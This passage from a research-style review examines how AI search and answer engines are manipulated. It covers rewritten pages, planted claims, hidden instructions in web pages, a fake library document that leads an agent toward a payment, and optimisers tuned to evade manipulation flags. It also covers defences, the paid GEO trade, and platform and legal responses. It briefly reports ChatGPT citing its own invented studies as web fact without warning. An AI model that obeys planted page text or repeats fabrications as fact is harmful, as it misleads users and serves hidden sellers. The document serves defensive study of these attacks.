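In the data-void study, a single page influenced 31% of the answers, so a propagandist doesn't need thousands of copies of a story that nobody else covers. Covering many subjects does help someone who doesn't know which questions people will ask, because each page is another chance to match one. Language models make those pages cheaper to produce, but a page that no search finds has no effect.

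The evidence is less clear on whether publishing many pages on the same subject helps. Guerra and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect several pages to be easier to find and to look like independent confirmation. Zhang and colleagues found that altering more forum pages helped with STORM but not with OmniThink, and Liu and colleagues got no citation from 40 posts on a self-hosted blog. So far, publishing more pages has not reliably made up for publishing them in the wrong place.

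Repetition could plausibly affect what a model learns in training more than which five or ten pages a search returns, but the audit and the single-page experiments don't isolate the effect on training. The network's size also doesn't prove that language models were necessary, because software can copy and translate existing articles in bulk.

### When AI answers become sources

AI-written text also reaches the web without anyone intending manipulation. People paste chatbot answers into forums and put them on their own websites, where a later search can find them. For example, the comment under Schneier's post gives Grok's verdict on the hot dog contest. That verdict was correct, but if Grok had repeated the story as true, the comment would have become a second source for it, and the claim could have stayed online after the original article was gone.

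Huang and colleagues warn that a preference for machine text could reinforce itself as search engines return more of it. Visokay and colleagues estimated how much machine text is already on the web, and the data-void experiment tested what happens when a model reads it. ChatGPT-5.2 wrote all 56 pages. When researchers later questioned it about them, it cited the pages in 45 of 168 answers and gave no warning in 30 of those 45. It was repeating studies and professors it had invented as if they were facts from the web. People supplied the false ideas and asked for convincing pages, so the experiment shows that a model can repeat its own false writing as fact, but not how often this happens by accident.

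Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers trained on machine-written passages instead of human ones developed a pronounced preference for machine text. Search companies that train their systems on recent web pages could strengthen this bias unintentionally, since models write more of those pages each year. The same may happen to the models that write the answers. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write less like people and more like earlier models as their training data changes.

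None of these experiments followed a chatbot's answer from a user's screen to a web page and then into another chatbot's answer, so it is unknown how often this happens. Researchers could find out by tracking the invented names and figures they already put in their test pages. If one of these appeared on a page they hadn't written, they could check whether it came from an AI answer and whether other AI systems had started to cite it.

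## Defences at each stage of an AI search

The company that runs an answer engine controls every step between a web page and the answer. It can refuse to fetch some sites, screen the text it fetches, change how the reranker scores pages, warn the reader model, check the finished answer and limit what an agent may do. Each measure catches only some kinds of manipulation, and most require extra computing or lose some honest pages.

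### Old search spam at the retrieval step

Most answer engines search through an existing search engine, so they benefit from decades of work against search spam. To find out how much spam still gets through, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, searched Google for 11,800 keywords, some tied to illegal goods and some to trending topics. Classifiers then picked out pages in the top 50 results that used a known form of deception. The test set has 1,000 such pages, each with the search that found it, and covers five techniques equally:

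- mixing promotions for illegal goods into copied legitimate text
- redirecting visitors from a hacked site with a good reputation
- cloaking, which means showing search engines one page and visitors another
- stuffing a page with popular keywords
- linking large networks of poor sites to one another

All of these pages were real spam that people outside the study had published. The researchers ran each search three times on nine systems. Four were commercial (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Komo), and five were open-source systems that ran on the researchers' own computers.

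| Step | Blocked, of the attacks that reached this step | Blocked by the end of this step |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Retrieval and reranking | 98.2% | 98.48% |
| Writing the answer | 85.2% | 99.78% |

The last column follows from the other figures, since an attack has to survive all three steps:

1 − (1 − 0.157) × (1 − 0.982) × (1 − 0.852) = 0.9978

On average, about two attacks in a thousand ended with a link to the spam page. However, the reader models in Perplexity and Komo each cited about a third of the spam pages that reached them.

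Some of this protection is accidental. ChatGPT did not search for 75.8% of the queries, and in 69.4% of those cases it had treated the keywords as a statement rather than a question. Query rewriting also helps, though nobody designed it as a defence. Spammers tune a page to an exact phrase, and when Chen and colleagues entered the engines' rewritten queries into Google, 98.16% of those queries no longer returned the spam page.

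The retrieval figure probably overstates how well engines recognise spam. The test counts a page as blocked whenever it is missing from the engine's results, but a legitimate page ranked 45th on Google would often be missing too. Jiang and colleagues found that the pages ChatGPT cites overlap little with Google's results anyway. The commercial models in the test, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5, are also several generations old.

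A preference for well-known sites provides some of the protection. Links to highly ranked domains were nearly 50% more common in ChatGPT's results than in Google's. But this preference doesn't protect against attackers who post on well-known sites, as in the Reddit attack by Zhang and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues then tested text aimed at the answer engine itself. They had GPT-4o-mini write 450 small websites, each promoting an invented brand of the same type of product. The sites were of nine kinds, with 50 of each, including plain ones for comparison. Some used short paragraphs, some used a question-and-answer layout, and some contained the searches that an engine would probably write. The researchers asked the engines to recommend a product and restricted the search to their own domain.

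Pages with short paragraphs made up the largest share of the test pages that Perplexity retrieved (28.1%) and cited (37.5%). Pages containing predicted searches made up 19.8% of those retrieved and 25% of those cited, while plain pages made up 7.3% of those retrieved and none of those cited. An even split among the nine kinds of page would give each about 11%.

These figures are shares of the successes, so they show which kind of page beat the others but not how often any of them would beat a real site. The numbers are also small. Perplexity's shares of cited pages are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests about eight citations. Open WebUI, one of the open-source systems, cited none of the pages, and the ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open them. Li and colleagues cite this study as evidence that manipulation aimed at the reader model succeeds where old spam fails. The study supports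 only the weaker claim that such text does better than plain text once an engine is reading the manipulator's site.

### Dropping sites and screening text

An operator can also discard risky pages after the search returns them. Zhang and colleagues tested this against their own attack by having Co-STORM ignore the eight platforms they had classed as user-generated content, which keeps text on those platforms out of the report. Co-STORM did not search again to replace the discarded pages, so the average number of sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 and the average number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9.

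The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the loss they measured is small. A scoring model rated the reports 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.30 without blocking. The variety of the sources, measured by how much their meanings differ, fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues point out that these measures are not very sensitive to what the sources contain. A report on antivirus software could lose every complaint from long-term users and still read well enough to get the same score. Blocking may also do more harm on OmniThink, which starts with only about six pages per question. The attacker can move to a forum that isn't blocked.

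An operator can be more selective by asking a language model whether each snippet looks manipulative, which takes one extra call per snippet. Checking only user-generated content would add 7% to 11% to the number of calls the three research systems make, and checking everything would add 33% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues calculated these increases but did not measure how much planted text the check would catch. A smaller classifier would use less compute but would need labelled examples of planted and honest posts, and the researchers know of no such collection.

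*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well three filters detect manipulated product descriptions. (This benchmark is unrelated to the question set of the same name by Aggarwal and colleagues.) The researchers applied 15 methods, including the token-tuning methods, TAP's automated trial and error, and ordinary rewriting styles, to 729 products in lists of up to ten. Software or a language model wrote all the altered text, and the tests ran offline. One filter looks for 78 promotional words and phrases, and another compares the perplexity of the new and old descriptions. The third asks a language model whether any of the wording seems written to sway the ranking instead of telling shoppers about the product.

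That judge model tended to give higher suspicion scores to altered descriptions than to originals for every method that meaningfully improved a product's rank. But a working filter needs a cut-off. The researchers set it so that the judge flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that the keyword filter flags. They then calculated the gain that remains if the platform replaces every flagged description with the original:

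remaining gain = average over all altered descriptions of (places gained × 1 if the filter missed it, 0 if it caught it)

At that setting, TAP and several of the strongest rewriting styles kept most of their gain. The keyword filter caught different methods, so using both would catch more but also flag more honest sellers. Even a 6% false-positive rate is high for a shopping assistant. If the mistakes are independent, the filter has about a 46% chance (1 − 0.94^10) of wrongly flagging at least one of ten honest listings.

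The same study suggests an easier protection, which is to keep a platform's ranking instructions private. This takes almost no effort and weakens token-tuning attacks. The token-tuning methods had full access to the ranking model's weights but not to the platform's instructions, and they raised products by only about 0.1 to 0.3 places in a list of ten. The six best rewriting styles gained about 0.7 to 1.1 places without any access to the ranking model. TAP gained the most, and it was the only method that could query the system with its real instructions. Limiting automated test queries might hinder TAP as well, though Nimase and colleagues did not test that.

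### Why truthful, fluent pages pass the filters

A fact-checker compares a page's claims with other evidence. If an antivirus maker rewrites its page to present the same laboratory results in a better order and a more confident tone, the fact-checker won't find any false claims.

A perplexity filter fails because it looks for surprising text, and language models write predictable text. Li and colleagues set the perplexity limit so that 99% of a sample of ordinary web pages passed. On their test set, the filter flagged untouched pages nearly twice as often (252 of 5,544, or 4.55%) as pages that a GEO method had rewritten (15 of 616, or 2.4%).

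Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with short planted passages. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary snippets of the same length, using three measures of how predictable a text is. The planted snippets were more predictable on all three, so a filter that removes surprising text would mostly remove things people had written. Removing predictable text instead would not help much. Given one snippet of each kind, the best measure would pick out the planted one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a filter would also penalise anyone who writes clearly.

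Some wording is hard even for a person to classify. A shop that expects people to search for the best and cheapest smartphone may describe its phones in those words, and models tend to favour text that matches the question. Nestaas and colleagues note that traditional search optimisation treats this kind of matching as good practice. To decide whether the phrase is manipulative, a filter might have to check whether the phones are the best and cheapest.

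### A correction to the reranker

Li and colleagues designed GEO Defender for pages that are accurate and fluent but rewritten to suit the engine's preferences. It has one part for the reranker and one for the reader model. It does not retrain the reader model, because a search company may rent it from someone else.

The first part, Shield Reranker, starts from a small open model, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, which judges whether a page is a good match for a query. A page's score s is the strength of the model's "yes" minus the strength of its "no". The method converts the scores of all candidate pages into shares that add up to 1:

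π(d) = e^(s(d)) / Σ e^(s(d′))

The sum runs over every candidate page d′. The researchers freeze the original model and attach a small set of extra weights, which are the only part that training changes. With π_0 for the shares from the frozen model and π_θ for the shares with the extra weights, the correction to a page is

r(d) = log( π_θ(d) / π_0(d) )

The value r is positive when the extra weights moved the page up and negative when they moved it down. Using r instead of the score lets the training target that change while the frozen model still provides the relevance judgement.

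Each training example has a query and three pages: an original page, a version of it that a GEO method rewrote, and another relevant page that nobody rewrote. The training teaches two preferences, for the original over the rewritten version and for the other page over the rewritten version. With only the original to compare, the model might learn quirks of those particular pairs. For each preference, training reduces

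loss = −log σ( 0.1 × [ r(preferred page) − r(rewritten page) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred page gains on the rewritten one. A consistency term, ( r(original) − r(other page) )², penalises the model for correcting the two honest pages by different amounts. The total is 1.10 times the loss for the original, plus 0.90 times the loss for the other page, plus 0.15 times the consistency term.

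Suppose the query is about antivirus software. The three pages are the maker's original page, its rewritten version and an independent laboratory's test, and the scores are invented:

| Page | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after | Correction r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten page | 2.0 | 55.0% | 0.5 | 19.8% | −1.02 |
| Laboratory's test | 1.2 | 24.7% | 1.3 | 44.1% | +0.58 |
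| Original page | 1.0 | 20.2% | 1.1 | 36.1% | +0.58 |

The rewritten page drops from first to last, and the laboratory's test still ranks above the original. Both honest pages have the same correction, so the consistency term is zero. The total loss falls from 1.39 before training to 1.23.

The model could also have taken a shortcut by raising only the original's score, by 1.6. The original would then rank first, but the rewritten page would still rank above the laboratory's test. The consistency term would be 1.6², or 2.56, and the total loss would rise to 1.69, which is higher than with no training.

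In a real search, the engine finds only one version of the maker's page, so Shield Reranker has to detect signs of rewriting without comparing the page to the original.

### Written guidance for the reader model

The second part of GEO Defender is a list of advice that the engine adds to the reader model's instructions. Li and colleagues call it an experience library. Its entries describe signs of manipulation, signs that a page is honest despite looking suspicious, borderline cases, and how to keep enough sources for a complete answer. The reader model uses the list to decide which pages to use normally, which to use only as a fallback, and which to ignore.

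The library starts empty and is built from only 36 examples, which combine 12 queries with three GEO methods. The reader model answers a batch of questions, and the software checks which answers cited the rewritten page and which ignored too many honest pages. An analysing model compares the good and bad results and proposes changes such as adding, refining, merging or removing an entry. A simple program checks that each change is valid. The library stops changing after four rounds, and the reader model then needs just one call per answer, with a longer prompt than before.

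The test had 88 new queries, each with ten web pages. The researchers rewrote one page with each of seven methods in turn, including AutoGEO and AgenticGEO, which made 616 cases. The reranker passed five pages to the reader model. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page. Benign evidence kept is the number of citations to untouched pages, as a percentage of the number when nobody had rewritten anything. These are averages over five reader models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

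| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign evidence kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.32% | 87.80% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.03% | 87.74% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 46.98% | 83.31% |
| GEO Defender | 6.20% | 94.12% |

The fixed warning told the model to watch for wording designed to influence which sources it chose. On GPT-5.5, it lowered the attack success rate from 45.45% to 36.36%, but it also made the model more reluctant to use sources in general, and its use of benign evidence fell from 89.66% to 71.67%.

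The two parts of GEO Defender differ in how much benign evidence they discard. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone cut attack success to 10.06% and kept 98.79% of the benign evidence. The library alone did about as well against attacks (10.39%) but kept only 77.99%. Together they cut attack success to 5.03% and kept 86.68%. If the two parts made independent mistakes, the combined attack success rate would be about 2.3%, so some rewritten pages must be hard for both to catch. An operator that wants to keep honest sources might reasonably use only the reranker.

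The attack success rate counts every citation of a rewritten page, including those the page would have received anyway. Before any defence, the reranker put 345 of the 616 rewritten pages (56%) in the top five of ten, where chance alone would put half. Li and colleagues do not report how often answers cited the same pages before rewriting. A defence that only cancelled the effect of the rewriting would return the rate to that level, and 6.20% is probably well below it. GEO Defender therefore seems to penalise rewritten pages instead of just removing their advantage. This may deter manipulation, but readers also lose any useful facts on those pages.

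An honest antivirus maker that used AutoGEO to tidy its page would face the same penalty. The training labels a page as an attack because a GEO method rewrote it, whatever the owner's intentions. The library includes much advice meant to protect honest pages that resemble rewritten ones, but the test includes no pages from honest owners who used a rewriting tool.

The 94.12% figure only compares counts, so it doesn't show that the answers cited the same honest pages as before. On Claude Opus 4.8 it was 105.25%, so the defended answers cited more untouched pages than the originals had. GPT-5.5 judged the quality of the answers and found an average change of −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2, with about a quarter of the answers worse and a quarter better. For answers that GPT-5.5 itself had written, quality fell slightly, by 0.12 (95% interval −0.21 to −0.03).

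### When the attacker knows about the defence

Li and colleagues did not test GEO Defender against attackers who adapt to it. Four of the seven rewriting methods were absent from its training, and it still worked well against them, with more variation for two. But none of those methods was designed to evade it. The code is public, so a seller could run Shield Reranker locally and rewrite a page until its score stopped falling. Optimisers such as AgenticGEO already revise their text according to an engine's responses, and would need little change to do this.

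Each test also had only one rewritten page among ten. If most sellers in a market rewrite their pages, the reranker has few untouched pages left to promote. The tests did not cover a live engine, planted claims or planted instructions.

SCI-Defense (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is a method for finding manipulated listings in product rankings. According to Li and colleagues, it combines perplexity with a check on the integrity of the text's meaning and a comparison among the candidates. The combination makes sense because CORE's fake reviews had ordinary perplexity, so only the other two signals could catch them. Li and colleagues object that SCI-Defense protects a single point in the pipeline, while their own method protects two.

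The simplest defence is a sentence or two in the ranking instructions. Bagga and colleagues told their shopping models to rank products with manipulative descriptions lower and to name any whose descriptions were questionable. They then had GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 listings with each of 14 openly manipulative prompts, which asked for tactics such as hidden commands, fake awards, invented testimonials, exaggerated praise and precise made-up statistics.

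Across 70 combinations of prompt and ranking model, listings tended to lose more places in the ranking when the model flagged them more often. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged most of the attacks. DeepSeek, Llama and Gemini flagged fewer, so the same sentence protects some models much better than others.

Bagga and colleagues also tested an attack that adapts to feedback. An optimiser revised four of the prompts over six rounds, using feedback from four ranking models, to raise listings' rank without getting them flagged. On average across the five models that judged the results, the share of flagged listings fell by 60 percentage points and the change in rank improved by 2.2 places. Before optimisation, all the listings written with the prompt that asked for exaggerated praise were flagged and they lost 4.14 places on GPT-5. Afterwards, each model flagged under 8% of them, and they gained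 0.52 places on GPT-5.

The researchers see this as good news, because prompts that started out manipulative ended up asking for careful, factual prose in a neutral tone. They conclude that sellers gain by improving their content rather than by manipulating the model. That may be true of exaggeration, which worked against sellers once the models had been warned. But the ranking models were given only the listing, so they could not have recognised an invented test result stated in a neutral tone unless it conflicted with something they had already learned. One of the four starting prompts imitated the style that language models prefer, and the models rarely flagged it even before the optimiser changed it.

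The warning worked much better here than the fixed warning in the GEO Defender tests, probably because the two were tested on different kinds of text. A model looking for manipulation is more likely to be suspicious of fake awards and hidden commands than of a well-organised page of accurate facts.

### Checking the finished answer

An operator can also examine the report before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues used two automatic measures of similarity in meaning to compare every report in which their attack had succeeded with the report that the same system wrote for the same question without the planted text. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions about the same topic.

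The altered reports were more similar to their clean versions than the clean reports were to one another. On one measure, where 1 means identical, Co-STORM's altered reports had an average similarity of 0.857 to their clean versions, while its clean reports averaged 0.723 with one another. The gap was similar for STORM and OmniThink. The researchers conclude that a similarity check cannot find the manipulation, because a recommendation for a fictional product changes only a sentence or two of a long report.

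The baseline makes the altered reports look more normal than they are. It compares answers to different phrasings of a question, such as one about free antivirus programs and one about the best paid program, while the altered and clean reports answer the same question. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would be fairer. An operator would not already have a clean report to compare with, but could produce one by running the question again without user-generated content.

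A narrower check might work better. The software could list each product the report recommends and look for evidence of it on independent sites. A fictional antivirus program would fail this check unless the attacker had also built a data void around its name. The check would require extra searches, and a genuine new company could fail it too. Zhang and colleagues did not test anything like this.

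### Defences against planted instructions

Defenders have more signs to look for in planted instructions than in truthful rewrites, because the instructions are often hidden and are addressed to software on pages meant for people.

The earliest defence is to choose the format in which the model receives a page. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed planted instructions less often when the format kept the page's structure, but many of those runs failed because the files were long.

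Search software can instead remove hidden text before the model sees it, by opening the page as a browser would and passing on only what a visitor could read. This would have stopped most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. It takes more computing than downloading the file, and it discards useful hidden material, such as image descriptions for blind readers and structured data on prices. It also does not stop visible instructions, which were the most common kind in Unit 42's collection.

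Detectors look for the instruction itself. The simplest ones match known phrases, but fewer than half of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues reviewed in Common Crawl were working instructions. Blocking every match would have removed more tutorials and news articles than attacks, and a user who asked about this subject would lose many of the best sources. Phrase matching also misses attacks that avoid the known phrases.

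A trained classifier or a language model can judge the meaning of a passage instead, but planted instructions are so rare that even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. About one Common Crawl address in 124,000 had one. A detector that caught every planted instruction and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages would flag about 1,240 ordinary pages for each real case. If an agent read 100 pages per task, the detector would wrongly flag about one of them. That is tolerable if the software quietly skips the page, but if it warned the user each time, people would soon stop reading the warnings.

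A language model used as a detector also reads the attacker's text. The page advertising military glasses was aimed at this kind of detector. An operator can reduce the risk by giving the detector no tools and accepting only a yes or no from it. The attacker could then still cause a wrong verdict but could not make the detector do anything else.

The remaining approach is to train the reader model to ignore orders in page text. SecAlign, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published in 2025, does this with preference optimisation, the family of techniques that also inspired Shield Reranker. The training data consist of a user's request, a text with an instruction planted in it, and two possible responses. One response carries out the request, and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second:

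loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π_θ(good) / π_0(good) ) − log( π_θ(bad) / π_0(bad) ) ] )

Here π_0 and π_θ are the probabilities the model assigns to a response before and during training, and β controls the strength of the preference. The formula has the same form as the reranker's, with responses in place of pages.

This kind of training adds no extra calls when the model is in use, but it can only be done by someone who owns the model or is able to retrain it. A search company that rents its reader model depends on the supplier for it. The training only makes attacks less likely to work, so an attacker who can test thousands of versions may still find one that does. It also must not make the model refuse legitimate directions on a page, such as an installation guide that a user has asked an agent to follow.

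The fake Python library documentation that Zscaler found exploits this difficulty. Limiting what the agent can do would help whether or not the model is deceived. If the payment tool in Zscaler's test had required the user's approval for each purchase, no model could have completed the payment by itself.

An operator can prevent data theft by removing the agent's access to private files or its ability to send information out, but this makes the agent less capable. Asking the user to approve actions interrupts the work the agent was supposed to take over, and a user who has approved twenty harmless purchases may approve the next one without checking who is being paid.

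## Rules against manipulation, and where legitimate optimisation ends

Filters miss a lot of manipulative text, so it matters a great deal whether anyone punishes its publishers. Many of these publishers are easy to find because they advertise.

### What clients pay for

Mint reports that Evan Bailyn's agency tries to make a client's hot tub ChatGPT's first answer to a question about sciatica by putting phrases such as "highest-rated for sciatica" next to the client's name on company blogs. Many of his clients are little-known makers of specialised goods. He says that AI systems now supply 44% of their referrals on average, and that Google supplied 90% a year earlier. One client wanted him to make ChatGPT say that the company wasn't based in China, but he couldn't because major news outlets had already covered its origins.

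Chinese vendors sell similar services at low prices. In March 2026, reporters from the news site The Paper gave a vendor 100 yuan (about $15) and the details of a cosmetic clinic they had made up. Within half a day, a leading AI platform ranked the clinic first on its list of reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI Product Placement* (2026). Monthly packages cost about 1,000 yuan.

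The state broadcaster CCTV ran a similar test for its consumer-rights gala on 15 March. *315 Gala Exposes AI "Poisoning" Trade* (Chen Guici, 2026) describes how an industry insider bought GEO software on a shopping site and invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing". The software wrote and posted articles about it. Two hours after the first two went online, a chatbot repeated the invented features when the insider asked about the Apollo-9. After 11 articles in three days, two AI models also listed it near the top of their recommendations when asked only for a good health wristband.

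That last result goes further than the data-void experiments, where every question contained the planted term, because the fake wristband had to compete with real ones in answers to a general question. But the account doesn't give the number of models CCTV tried, so it's unclear whether two successes is a high or low rate.

In the programme's transcript on Huanqiu, one vendor promises a top-three place on any platform and says clients must keep paying for new articles because the models change every week. Another says people trust the answers because they don't know they are reading advertising.

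Some GEO clients are listed companies. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), in a summary the outlet labels as AI-generated, cites a GEO executive who says companies and vendors meet before earnings announcements to shape what chatbots tell investors. A vendor charges roughly 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantees that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the client's version. Some clients also pay to plant damaging material about competitors. The guarantee is hard to check because vendors cannot see what investors ask in private.

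Chinese practitioners call the dishonest methods "black-hat" GEO and the honest ones "white-hat". A leading white-hat vendor told Chen Guici that it reviews every article and publishes nothing false. It also offers to bury customers' complaints about slow service under large numbers of positive articles.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this trade. The consultancy iiMedia put the Chinese market at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. In January 2026, Analysys's *China GEO Industry Market Development Report 2026* put it at 250 million yuan, about 140 times less, presumably because the two consultancies counted different things.

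### What the search companies forbid

Google changed its definition of spam on 15 May 2026, the day it announced its guide to optimising for AI features. The earlier definition covered web content "designed to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems in order to rank highly". The definition in Google's current spam policies covers "techniques used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems into featuring content prominently", and one of its two examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Read literally, the old definition did not cover a page that ranked poorly but still shaped an AI answer. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google told site owners that the change was meant to clarify that the policies cover all of Search.

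Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results after an automated check or a human review. Several of the detailed rules apply to methods that sellers use on AI readers. Google forbids text that site owners hide solely to manipulate search engines, false information about a business, and the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether a person or a model writes them. It also forbids unauthorised automated searches, which an attacker would need in order to run WARP's reconnaissance stage at scale.

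The policy covers Google Search, not ChatGPT. A demotion by Google may still have some effect on ChatGPT because, according to court filings that Mint mentions, OpenAI has bought scraped Google results.

A larger weakness is that Google can only punish pages and websites. If a seller plants a comment in a Reddit thread, Google can demote the thread, along with all the honest replies, but the seller's own shop keeps its ranking unless Google connects it to the comment.

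Google may penalise a page that someone placed on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's reputation, but in the European Economic Area it may only rank the page separately, on its own merits. That still removes much of the advantage, since the seller was paying for the host's reputation.

Google began rolling out its second spam update of the year in June 2026. Search Engine Journal reports that the update enforces existing policies, including the one on AI responses, but that Google hasn't said whether it will catch this kind of manipulation with a dedicated update, its automated system SpamBrain or human reviewers. The report includes no evidence that manipulated answers became rarer. Outsiders would struggle to measure a change, because site owners have no dashboard that shows when AI answers cite or omit them.

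Other companies describe safeguards more than rules. OpenAI told Mint that it works to detect, disrupt and expose low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence, and Google said its Gemini models filter and check data to prevent large-scale gaming. According to Caixin Global, Tencent's Yuanbao chatbot filters sources in several layers, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. None of these statements mentions a penalty for sellers who get caught.

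### What moderators did

Volunteers do some of the enforcement. In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a busy subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). "Companies are using us for AEO", they wrote in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. AEO, or AI-engine optimization, is another name for GEO.

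Zhang and colleagues say that some communities, which they don't name, changed their moderation in response to an early version of the WARP paper. If r/biohackers is one of them, the link looks weak, because 404 Media reported the ban a week before it reported on the paper, and the moderators blamed the companies' spam. The moderators may have seen the draft earlier, though.

A moderator of the subreddit later gave an example in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Someone posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about cholesterol. After the thread attracted comments, the author edited the post to add a link to the app, supposedly because people kept asking. The moderator deleted the thread and believes the app's makers wrote the post and used bots for some of the comments.

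The ban removes honest questions about peptides along with the advertising, and it doesn't cover comments on existing threads, only new posts. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators can't reasonably delete a restaurant tip on the grounds that it might mislead an AI model, since real diners post tips too.

Reddit says that it has fought manipulation for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. A case on Wikipedia suggests that careful fakes can still last a long time. Zhang and colleagues describe an editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history on the Chinese edition that went undiscovered for over a decade.

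### What the law reaches

China has punished GEO firms under existing laws. In June 2026 a Beijing district regulator fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan (about $7,300). Yang Liang (2026), in *Baifu Technology Fined 50,000 Yuan*, reports that the firm had published an article claiming a score of 99.6, a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted the figures from competitors' advertising and paid to place them on several platforms to raise its position in AI search. Inspectors also found six plaques on its office wall with honours such as "most influential brand" in Chinese GEO. The firm had bought them for 2,400 yuan in total.

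In October a regulator in Shenzhen fined another GEO provider the same amount, 50,000 yuan, for false advertising, according to IT Home's *Shenzhen GEO Provider Fined 50,000 Yuan*. The firm had used software to probe AI models' preferences, then posted made-up industry ratings on several social platforms.

Neither fine is much of a deterrent. Each equals what a single listed company pays a vendor for a quarter, according to Caixin Global. If one offender in ten were caught, a fine of this size would add 5,000 yuan to the expected cost of a campaign. In Hu's model of competing sellers, such a small increase would probably not change whether a seller attacks.

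A platform can also sue. eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026) describes a case in which the operator of a social network took action over AI tools that mass-produced fake recommendations for its users. The court found this to be unfair competition and ordered the two companies behind the tools to stop and pay 100,000 yuan in damages, according to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026). Those posts were for human readers, but a fake review written for a chatbot would harm a platform in much the same way.

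Lawyers disagree about how much existing law covers. Shen Cheng, a partner at the law firm JunHe, told Chen Guici that no statute settles whether feeding content to AI models counts as advertising. He compares the situation to the early days of paid search. China began requiring clear labels on paid search results only after the death of a student with cancer who had spent nearly 200,000 yuan at a hospital he found high in Baidu's results.

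Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition-law scholars at Nankai University, think the gap is narrower. In *Clarifying the Boundary Between GEO "Optimisation" and "Poisoning"* (2026), they argue that the ban on false commercial claims already covers invented rankings, and that a regulator need not prove that any AI system cited them or that any customer believed them. Showing that a seller unlawfully disrupted the engine itself is harder. An engine that cites a false page may be working normally, and its answers vary, so a single one proves little. They suggest repeated tests over time, alongside records of what the seller published and when.

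In the United States, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule bans reviews by people who don't exist, including AI-written ones, and bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. Two recent disputes are useful analogies. In *Montway v. Nexus*, a federal court in Illinois let false-advertising claims go ahead over an alleged search-optimisation campaign to disparage rival car-transport brokers (Tushnet, *court allows TM and false advertising claims*, 2026). In May 2026, Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay nearly $1 million over the FTC's allegation that they had lied when they said their AI service could target advertisements using people's conversations (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims*, 2026). A GEO vendor that guarantees a top-three place takes a similar risk if it cannot deliver.

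The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false consumer reviews and undisclosed paid articles. The best-known recent European case instead concerns a search company's liability. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Munich court ruled on 12 June 2026 that an AI summary, unlike a list of links, is Google's own content, so Google can be directly liable for its errors. The summary had wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The ruling is preliminary. If it stands, search companies will have a stronger reason to screen their sources, but the case didn't involve a claim planted by an outsider.

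No penalty for planting text aimed at AI readers has been widely reported yet in the United States or the European Union, though settlements and lower-court cases are easy to miss.

### What honest optimisation is good for

An engine can only cite published material that it can find and read. A small manufacturer whose product details sit in a scanned brochure may lose to a competitor with a worse product and a clear web page. For such a firm, GEO partly means putting accurate facts into words that customers use. Google's guidance on generative AI accepts the use of AI tools for research and for adding structure to original content. Chen Bing and Zhu regard publishing true, checkable information as ordinary competition, even if a company repeats it often.

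Honest pages also fill data voids, as the real DeBank site did in Zscaler's tests. A company that describes its products accurately, under the names people search for, leaves less room for an impostor.

Optimisation can help readers because an engine has better evidence when every seller's page is clear. This is true even though, as critics usually object, sellers only take ranking places from one another. The defence does not apply to Bailyn's hot tub, because ten blogs that call it "highest-rated for sciatica" give readers no information about the tub unless someone has rated it.

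### Three tests and four hard cases

A rule could judge the author's intent, the technique or the effect on the user. Google mixes intent with technique, since its rules turn on phrases such as "primary purpose" but also list forbidden methods. The definition of manipulation given earlier, changing an output in ways the user would reject if told, is a test of effect. The three tests give different results on the same page:

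| Case | Intent | Technique | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A truthful page that a model rewrote to get cited | Doubtful, because the aim is citation | Passes if the rewriting added nothing false | Usually acceptable, but may crowd out better sources |
| A firm's own "best of" list with itself in first place | Doubtful, because the aim is promotion | Passes if the scores are real and the owner is clear | Fails if the answer presents the list as independent |
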